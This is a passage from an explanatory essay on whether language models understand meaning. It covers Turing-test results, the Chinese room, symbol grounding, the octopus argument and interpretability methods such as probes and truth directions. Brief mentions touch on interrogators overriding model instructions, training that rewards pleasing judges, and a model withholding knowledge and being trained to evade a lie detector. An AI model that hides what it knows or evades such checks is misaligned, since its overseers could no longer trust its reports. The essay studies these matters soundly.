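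Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges were right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Who are you?* (2026), a much larger online game, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

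### Why a five-minute pass falls short of Shieber's conditions

The main problem with the games is what the interrogators asked and what they were judging, not the length. The games had a median of eight messages, and even short messages would soon add up to more than the nine words that a model-sized table could cover.

Shieber's calculation requires questions drawn at random from everything an examiner could say. The interrogators' questions were not a random sample. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Language models have an advantage in small talk because people have written so much about everyday life and feelings. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did so.

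The interrogators also decided which witness seemed more human, whereas Shieber's examiner decides whether the replies are sensible. The 73% in the table is therefore not a proportion of sensible replies, so Shieber's formula does not apply to the 254 games GPT-4.5 played with the persona. The formula would give a chance of about one in eight million for that number of games, but that figure is not valid here. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. One of the more reliable reasons for choosing the real person was that he or she didn't know something, so a knowledgeable machine has to hide what it knows to seem human.

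The effect of the persona shows the same difficulty. GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, yet its score doubled when it had instructions about whom to imitate. Whatever it understood about the world was presumably the same in both. Jones and Bergen reply that some instruction is necessary, since a model that admits to being an AI will fail for a trivial reason. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than about half of its human competitors. That is a good reason to think the models are skilled at imitating people in short conversations, though Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

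A test closer to Shieber's would use hundreds of separate conversations and ask judges whether the replies made sense. An examiner can't list every possible conversation, so they can't sample from all of them with equal probability. They have to choose a range of subjects and kinds of question, sample from it at random, and claim a general capacity only within that range.

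## The view that text alone cannot give meaning

Shieber's examiner asks whether a machine's replies make sense. Some philosophers and linguists object that the replies make sense only to their readers, because a language model arranges marks and the readers supply the meaning. People often cite three arguments for this view as if they were one, but they apply to different machines. John Searle's applies to every computer program, even one that controls a robot. Stevan Harnad's applies to systems whose symbols have no connection to the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's applies to systems that learn only from text.

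### A man who follows rules

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has an English rule book that identifies Chinese characters only by their shapes and tells him which ones to hand out when others come in. People outside hand in a Chinese story and questions about it, and the rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English. From outside, his answers look equally competent in both languages, but he understands only the English questions.

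Searle was responding to programs from the 1970s that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat it, though the story never mentions it, and some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle replied that in the room he does everything the computer does. If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

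The man in Searle's Chinese room could follow rules for doing a language model's arithmetic by hand. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would take about 2,200 years to produce a token. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, so it applies to today's models as well as to the story-understanding programs he discussed.

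According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that understands Chinese, much as a single brain cell is part of a person who understands English. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might support a second set of beliefs, which the man can't report in English. If someone asked him in Chinese whether he understood Chinese, the rules would presumably lead him to answer that he did. The story shows convincingly that the man doesn't understand. To conclude that the system doesn't understand either, Searle also has to assume that the man would notice any understanding the program produced in him, and the story gives little reason to believe this.

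The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that running a program is not enough. He also thinks the camera and limbs don't help. If he sat inside the robot's head, some of the characters he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still be matching shapes.

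### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret them. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, but a person with no language has no known meanings to start from.

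Harnad proposes connecting a small number of basic words to the ability to recognise things through the senses, then using those words to define others. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra the first time she saw one. Text can therefore carry a good deal of meaning, provided some of its words are already connected to the world. Unlike Searle, Harnad describes a missing part that engineers might be able to add.

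This led Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, to propose a harder, robotic version of the Turing test. He calls the usual version the "pen-pal" test, because only words go in and out, and accepts Searle's room as a counterexample to it. In the robotic version, a candidate must also be able to do everything that people do with objects. Harnad finds it hard to imagine how our words could mean what they do if we had never identified or handled the things they are about. He accepts that passing even the robotic test wouldn't prove that a machine has a mind.

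The philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). When somebody says "It's raining", we assume they have felt rain on their skin. Chen thinks that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) in response to claims that language models understand language. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They represent meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what someone intends to communicate with it. Understanding is getting from *e* to the right *i*. A model that learns by predicting text is trained on many expressions but not on the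 intents paired with them.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts, and learns to use them interchangeably. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

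At first A notices nothing, because small talk follows familiar patterns. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but can send the sort of praise that B used to send, and A takes it for B's opinion. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

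The story suggests two separate conclusions, that O will fail in an emergency and that O never learned what the words mean. The first now looks doubtful. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. This isn't a strict test of the story, since O had read only two people's messages. But we can no longer expect a model that hasn't learned what words mean to fail in an obvious way.

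The conclusion about meaning depends on the premise that patterns among words don't determine what the words are about. The bear example isn't needed for it. The definition of meaning doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, since people can often work out one half of a relation from the other, as a detective does with footprints. An invented example shows why the premise is plausible. Suppose Arlo, Benn and Corra are towns, and a learner reads in an unknown language that Arlo is *vek* of Benn and Benn is *vek* of Corra. With enough sentences of this kind, the learner can infer that Arlo is *vek* of Corra and work out the order of the towns. But the sentences would be the same whether *vek* meant "north of", or meant "south of" and the towns lay in the opposite order. Text about sunshine or snow would help only if the learner already knew what those words meant.

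People who accept all this can still disagree about what the learner has missed. Someone who thinks the order of the towns is most of what there is to know will say the learner understands nearly everything except a direction. Bender and Koller would say the learner has found only patterns in form.

In slides from a talk, Bender (2026) says that children learn language through rich social interaction, so it is misleading to compare a language model's training on text with a child's learning from what they hear.

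### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a newer argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Its premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking the object is an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners would naturally choose the other meaning.

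They extend this to words that aren't ambiguous, because marks mean nothing by themselves and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she may be talking about a car in British English or about footwear in Canadian English, and her intention determines which dialect she is speaking. It is enough that she has a concept corresponding to the word and speaks because of a thought containing that concept, even if she doesn't think about any of this consciously.

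Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions is weaker. They say that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only until attention adds information from the surrounding words, after which the model's activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also argue that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has must be about tokens and not about bats.

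Perhaps a model's output inherits meaning from its training data. A photocopier has no intentions either, yet a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier works by preserving its input. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and write the same replies as one trained on English, so what the training data meant would make no difference. This is the puzzle about *vek* applied to a whole language. Real people probably couldn't produce such texts, though, because what they write depends on what happens to them. A community with different meanings would probably need a very different world to end up with the same sentences.

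### How readers supply the meaning

Anyone who holds that a model's output means nothing has to explain why it seems meaningful and why people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by reads the sentence automatically, and in effect pretends that an English speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that would answer the question. Readers can gain knowledge this way, even though nobody has told them anything.

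The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, based on research into how people communicate. Readers work out what an author must have been trying to convey by using their beliefs about the author and about what they both know, though we tend to think readers just unpack meaning the author put into the words. Bender concludes that "we have to imagine a mind behind the text" to make sense of it. This works well when a person wrote the text, but we do the same thing by reflex when a machine produced it. Joseph Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw ELIZA's simple rules would realise it understood nothing, and he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but still only manipulate linguistic form.

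Bender took the same position in interviews with five researchers that the magazine *Undark* published in September 2026. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interviews, reports that Bender sees no convincing signs of real thinking in current models, and that she says people use their own knowledge and experience to give a chatbot's answers meaning. This makes the models' abilities harder to judge than they seem. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) complains that the interviews never explain how people attach meaning to words, and suspects that the experts don't know.

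Bender's account gives good reason to distrust the feeling that somebody is there, since readers would have that feeling whether or not the machine understood anything. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out, this doesn't mean that every such impression is wrong. The account also explains some replies better than others. When O vaguely praises the catapult, A can easily read an opinion into the praise. But when a model gives the answer to a hard sum, a reader who didn't know the answer can't have supplied it. Nor can a computer that runs a program written by a model have supplied the program's meaning, since it doesn't interpret the program as a message from anyone.

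### Other sources of meaning

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the idea that meaning must depend on reference to things outside language. Their view, conceptual role semantics, is that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in reasoning. This fits words like "and" well, since "and" doesn't refer to any object. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", seems to know what "and" means. On this view, if a model's internal states stand in the right relations, they could have meaning even though the model learned only from text.

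Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and", with current flowing only when two switches are on, even though the circuit doesn't refer to anything. The pattern expresses "and" only if the things it connects are already statements. This is a fair objection to defining a single word by its role, but defenders of conceptual role semantics appeal to a whole network of concepts, and a circuit with two switches has hardly any of that structure.

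Other critics accept that words have to refer to things, but argue that people manage this with very little contact with those things. In Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but she has still said something about Peano. She can do this because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has to intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. If she liked the sound of "Peano" and gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would no longer be referring to the mathematician.

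In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière propose that a model's training history could connect its internal states to the world. They draw on the idea that a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, an internal state of a model might represent something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training kept it for that reason. Training on prediction alone may favour only states that carry information about text. But if the judges who rank a model's answers in later training prefer true ones, that training favours states that carry information about the world.

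This contradicts Hattiangadi and Schoubye on a question of fact, since they treat later training as more token prediction. Mollo and Millière describe more accurately how developers train chatbots. Their conclusion is less certain, because judges may reward answers that merely sound right, and training would then select for pleasing the judges. The case is stronger when developers run a model's programs and reward the ones that work, but this selects for information about programs rather than about things such as bears.

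Many current models also process images, use tools and act on the results. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't directly apply to these models, which have more than form to learn from. For Harnad, how much this helps depends on what the system can do with things. Melanie Mitchell, also interviewed in *Undark*, gives an example that Antipov describes. A chatbot explaining how to fix a dishwasher says to press the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine and probably work out which one to press, while a model that wrote the instructions might not be able to follow them. A model with a camera could at least try. Searle would say the camera doesn't help, because the picture reaches the program as more numbers. Mollo and Millière also think that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A system could process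 images without having any state whose function is to track the things in them.

### Passing information out of the language system

The brain may similarly separate processing language from knowing what it is about. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the brain's core language system, a network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes, understands sentences only shallowly. It recognises words, works out how they fit together, and builds a rough version of their meaning from patterns of use. On this account, deep understanding requires sending this information to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places and also respond to things other than language.

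The language system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that it doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. Severe damage to the language system can leave people's grasp of concepts intact. The clearest evidence that it exports information to other regions comes from the right temporo-parietal junction, which responds when people read about what a character believes. This region doesn't respond during a logically similar task about a physical representation, but it does respond to silent films that make viewers think about people's thoughts. The evidence for most other regions is limited, and some studies have found no export. Casto and colleagues add that activity in these regions doesn't guarantee deep understanding, since a reader can try to picture a scene and fail.

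Casto and colleagues compare the language system with early models such as GPT-2, which were fluent but bad at using language to get things done. The hypothesis suggests that a model with only this shallow processing will write well but make mistakes when it has to keep track of a situation. It doesn't imply that every model trained on text will stay shallow. Developers can connect a model to a vision system or a logic program. Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that even models trained only on text can develop separate internal specialisations for language and other kinds of thinking. They leave open whether deep understanding in a model requires extra components.

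Researchers could test this by disabling the parts of a model that seem to handle, say, physical reasoning. If the comparison with the brain is right, the model should get worse at questions about falling objects while its grammar stays the same. The claim about understanding itself is harder to test because, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a text.

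### What an experiment could change

No experiment on a model's behaviour could refute Searle, because he assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. A discovery about the model's internal workings could not refute him either, because he would treat whatever researchers found as more symbols for the man to shuffle. Someone who is certain that no program can understand gives the hypothesis a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Only a philosophical argument, such as a better version of the systems reply, could change their mind.

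Harnad's condition is partly testable, because researchers can check whether a robot picks out the things its words name. Experiments can also weaken Bender and Koller's premise about patterns among words. Some networks trained only on lists of game moves or on program code come to represent the game board or the state of the program, so a learner can work out more from text about what it describes than the octopus story suggests. But these results can't show that a model has grasped meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because a learner could recover the whole structure without knowing what it is a structure of, as with *vek*.

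Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models can't have implicit beliefs or intentions is more open to challenge from evidence than they seem to realise. They define implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with those things' properties, and implicit intentions as connections from such units to behaviour. Researchers can look for both in a model. Suppose they found units that tracked the difference between the two kinds of bat, and altering those units changed the model's replies as predicted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then have to strengthen their definition or give up the claim.

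All of these views are compatible with accepting every claim about what models can do. The man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models write fluent, informative and useful text. If a model wrote a correct proof of an important theorem, they could accept the proof and still say that mathematicians had given it its meaning. Bender does dispute many claims about capability, arguing that they extrapolate from a limited set of test questions without a theory of how the system gets its answers. That objection is separate from the octopus argument, and researchers could answer it with better tests and explanations.

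## The view that the evidence is inside the model

A stored table, a shortcut and careful reasoning can all produce the same sensible reply. One way to tell them apart is to examine the computation that produced the reply. Nobody can do this in much detail with a human brain, but researchers who have a language model's weights can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses this access to work out how networks produce their outputs. Some philosophers think it provides the best evidence about whether a model understands anything.

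*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) argues for this view against a well-known report in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychologists' tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that interpreting such tests depends on background knowledge about the test-taker. When a child passes the test about Maxi's chocolate, we assume she is doing roughly what an adult does, because biology and brain research show that their brains are alike. We have no similar grounds for that assumption about a language model, which was also trained on much of the internet.

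Like Block, he argues that an unintelligent process can produce intelligent-looking behaviour. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to small, unintended cues from the people around him. Investigators discovered this from behaviour alone, by comparing the horse's answers to questioners who knew the solutions with his answers to questioners who didn't. This is a point in favour of Friedman and Duede's argument for starting from behaviour.

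Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a reason why behaviour may not be enough evidence. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might use the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils. Testing it on a picture of a cat with floppy ears would show which of these two rules fits its behaviour, but so would other rules that nobody has thought to test. Budding therefore looks for an internal structure that causes the behaviour, so that researchers can predict what altering that structure will do.

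In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models' internal states meet the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires would require.

To show what examining a model's internals can reveal, Grzankowski discusses how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom left the shop, Ann gave the milk to". The model correctly continues with "Tom". Researchers traced this answer to three groups of attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. One group detects that a name has occurred twice, another stops later heads from attending to that name, and the third copies the remaining name. Grzankowski thinks this is closer to counting words than to understanding "give",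 which might involve knowing that people rarely give things to themselves. He sees a more promising sign of understanding in a network trained on Othello moves, which appears to use an internal representation of the board.

The discovery also suggests which sentences to test. If the text says that Ann and Tom left the shop, that Tom was tired and that Ann gave the milk to somebody, a person would still answer "Tom", but the rule leaves no name to copy because both names have occurred twice.

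### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. They ask what a network would need inside it to make different kinds of connections, and describe three levels of understanding, each building on the one before.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms one thing can take. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in a model's input as a name, as "the orange bridge in San Francisco", as a sentence in Japanese or as a photograph. To connect these, the model needs a feature, an internal pattern that responds to the bridge in all of them. Training a model to predict text can produce such features, because a network that distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge will make fewer errors about what comes next. This training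 would not favor learning a distinction that never helped with prediction.

A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features in ways that match facts about the world. Between its attention layers, a transformer has layers that process each token's activations separately, and these seem to handle much of the recall of facts. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the weights in such a layer can activate features for San Francisco and for 1937, the year the bridge opened, and suppress others, such as the one for Los Angeles. Some networks, such as the Othello network, also update an internal record as a situation changes. But the layers that store facts would store a falsehood just as easily if the training text repeated it often enough. Beckmann and Queloz say understanding depends on connections that hold in the actual world, so establishing this kind of understanding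 requires checking the facts as well as examining the network.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit, a group of components that carries out a reusable procedure, so the network no longer depends on stored cases. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned a general method for a kind of addition.

A simpler circuit, the induction head, shows how a network can follow a procedure that works for any content. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later. When the network processes "Jordan", an early attention head records that this token came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head uses that record to find "Jordan" and makes it more probable as the next token. The circuit works equally well on random tokens that never appeared together in training. Beckmann and Queloz don't count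 this as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts, but it is more than a stored association between two names.

### Crude and general mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that language models usually understand what they write. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim recall to general procedures, that run at the same time and jointly determine the output. For example, when Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" raise the probability of every sport, while his name raises "basketball" and suppresses the others. Together these processes give the right answer, though neither resembles a person remembering a fact.

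A crude mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit in some models that correctly handles the form of simple logical arguments, yet the same models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing a shortcut and overriding it.

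Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues which suggests that the mixture extends across whole models. The experimenters measured how much a model's average error rose when they changed its weights slightly. The error rises more for weights that many kinds of text depend on than for weights that only a few texts depend on. Removing the weights with a small effect made the model much worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

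So finding a general circuit in a model doesn't show that the circuit produced any particular answer. To show that, researchers have to trace how the model produced the answer. Beckmann and Queloz also conclude that people should trust a model less than a person with the same record of correct answers, since the record doesn't show how many of those answers came from shortcuts.

### Reading activations with a probe

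A common way to look for information inside a network is to train a probe. Researchers choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, and collect examples that they have labelled. They run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe then computes

probability = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

*w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The number *b* shifts the total up or down, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the shifted total into a probability, which is above 0.5 only when that total is positive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, and the researchers then test the probe on new examples.

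Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two activations and a trained probe has *w* = (0.5, 1) and *b* = 0. For "Paris is in France" the activations are (1, 2), so the total is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 and the probability of "true" is 0.92. For "Paris is in Spain" they are (−1, −2), so the total is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. If we plot activations as points, *w* gives the direction from "false" towards "true", which researchers call a truth direction. A real layer has thousands of activations, and so thousands of dimensions.

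A high score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task in 2019. If the probe is meant to read a word's part of speech, the researchers assign each word a random label and keep it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a verb throughout. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

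For example, one probe might score 95% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, a selectivity of 35 points. A larger probe might score 96% and 90%, a selectivity of 6 points. The larger probe's higher score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that the model has organised words by part of speech, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers.

Even a selective probe can mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for false positives. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with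 random weights. Researchers should therefore check whether a method finds the same thing in an untrained network, which can't have learned it.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe tests only for the property its designer chose, but sparse autoencoders can find features nobody thought to look for. Researchers developed them because single neurons in a network often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a very large number that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can represent each with its own direction, with only a little interference between them.

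A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these features. It turns the model's activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, and then uses *f* to build a copy of the activations, *ĥ*. In a typical version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises bad copies. The second penalises large values in *f*, which can't be negative, so that most of them are zero for any given text. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the texts that produce the highest values of one entry, such as *f*₂₀₀, and try to work out what those texts have in common.

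In 2024 Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. To test whether this was only a feature for bridges or landmarks in general, the researchers checked what else activated it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly, but it reached its highest values only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Another feature responded to transport links of all kinds, including ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

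Researchers still disagree about how well these features match the ones the model uses. An autoencoder may split one concept into several features or find patterns that the method itself created. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and can mostly study neurons directly. In preliminary checks of one language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. If he is right, it will be much easier to learn what the parts of a network respond to, but researchers will still have to explain how the parts work together.

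### Changing the activations

Probes and autoencoders show which activations occur with which inputs. To find out whether a pattern affects what the model does, researchers change it. Anthropic's researchers fixed Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum activation. Claude's replies then came back to the bridge whatever the subject, and when someone asked Claude about its own physical form, the reply was that it was the bridge.

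Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can control the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strength, because a value ten times the normal maximum never occurs in ordinary use. Switching the feature off would be a better test of its normal role. If the model then failed at questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but still answered questions about other bridges, the feature would very probably be part of how it normally answers.

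Researchers can also change a model's weights. In an experiment that Budding describes, they altered the weights that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris so that the model placed it in Berlin. The edited model's directions to the tower then went past the Brandenburg Gate. This suggests that other parts of the model draw on the altered connection. If the edit had affected only the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", it would have been easy to explain as a new stored phrase.

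### When a pattern counts as a representation

Philosophers have used these methods to set conditions for saying that an internal pattern represents something. The details vary, but most accounts that Beckmann and Queloz and Grzankowski draw on include three:

- The pattern carries information about the thing.
- The model uses that information in producing its output.
- The pattern can be wrong, so there is a difference between applying it correctly and misapplying it.

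Grzankowski takes his version from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An animal might have a brain state that occurs when fruit hangs overhead. If reaching up when the state occurs gets the animal fed, learning may connect the state to the movement of its arm. The state then causes the movement because it indicates fruit, so Dretske says it represents fruit. A thermostat's metal strip indicates temperature and switches on the heating, but only because an engineer arranged it that way. Like Mollo and Millière, Grzankowski thinks training could give a language model's internal states a meaning of their own, as learning does for the animal's brain state.

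The word "because" matters, since a signal can have effects unrelated to its meaning. In another of Dretske's examples, a soprano sings a word that means love and the note shatters a glass. The pitch breaks the glass, and would do so whatever the word meant. Similarly, changing a group of activations may alter a model's output for reasons unrelated to the information a researcher read from them. Interventions are more convincing when the output changes in the specific way one would expect from the supposed meaning, as it did with the directions to the Eiffel Tower.

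The third condition is the hardest to test. Suppose the Golden Gate feature also became fully active for a picture of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon, which looks very similar. The model might have mistaken one bridge for the other, or the feature might stand for red suspension bridges in general, in which case there was no mistake. We can't tell which from activations alone. On Mollo and Millière's account, the answer depends on what training selected the feature to track, so we would need to know why training kept it.

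The choice between descriptions can matter in practice. Grzankowski imagines two models that reject the same mortgage applicants, all of them Hispanic. One model uses an irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly in these cases, and the other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Both are unacceptable, but he argues that only the second is implementing racism, and we couldn't tell which model that is from their decisions alone.

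### The search for a truth direction

Attempts to read truth from a model's activations show how hard it is to know what a probe has found. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a simple statement was true. It did much better than guessing, even on topics missing from its training examples. This suggested that a model might have an internal record of what is true, separate from what it says.

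Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested probes of this kind on negated statements. A probe that reads truth should give "Paris is not in Spain" a high score, but probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it. The toy example from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation follows whether the statement is true, and the second follows whether the two place names go together. The probe still has *w* = (0.5, 1) and *b* = 0:

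| Statement | Activations | Total | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

In statements without "not", the names go together exactly when the statement is true, so training on these statements doesn't determine which of the two activations the probe should use. The probe gives more weight to the second activation, which varies more, so it is wrong about every negated statement. A probe trained on all four statements would learn to ignore the second activation. With *w* = (2, 0), it would give both true statements 0.88 and both false ones 0.12.

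In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed much the same fix for real models. They found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not the statement contains "not", and another whose effect reverses when it does. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn the first direction.

The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at every layer of a model on simple statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes in layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds well. A researcher who tested only simple statements might therefore choose layer 5 and report a truth direction that is reversed for negated statements.

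*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure depends more on the model than on the probe, and that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. But a probe passed its negation test by doing any better than chance, which is a low bar for a method meant to reveal what a model represents as true.

These repairs make it less likely that the probes just follow familiar combinations of words. For simple factual statements, however, what is true, what most people say is true and what the model treats as true are nearly always the same. To tell which of these a probe detects, researchers need statements on which the three differ, such as popular misconceptions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have shown that changing activations along a truth direction can make a model treat false statements as true, so at least some of these directions affect what the model does. But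 a direction that followed common opinion could have the same effect.

The problem is worse when a model's output differs from what it believes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read knowledge that a model withholds. The paper also shows that developers can train a model to evade this method, and recommends using it as only one of several checks in an audit.

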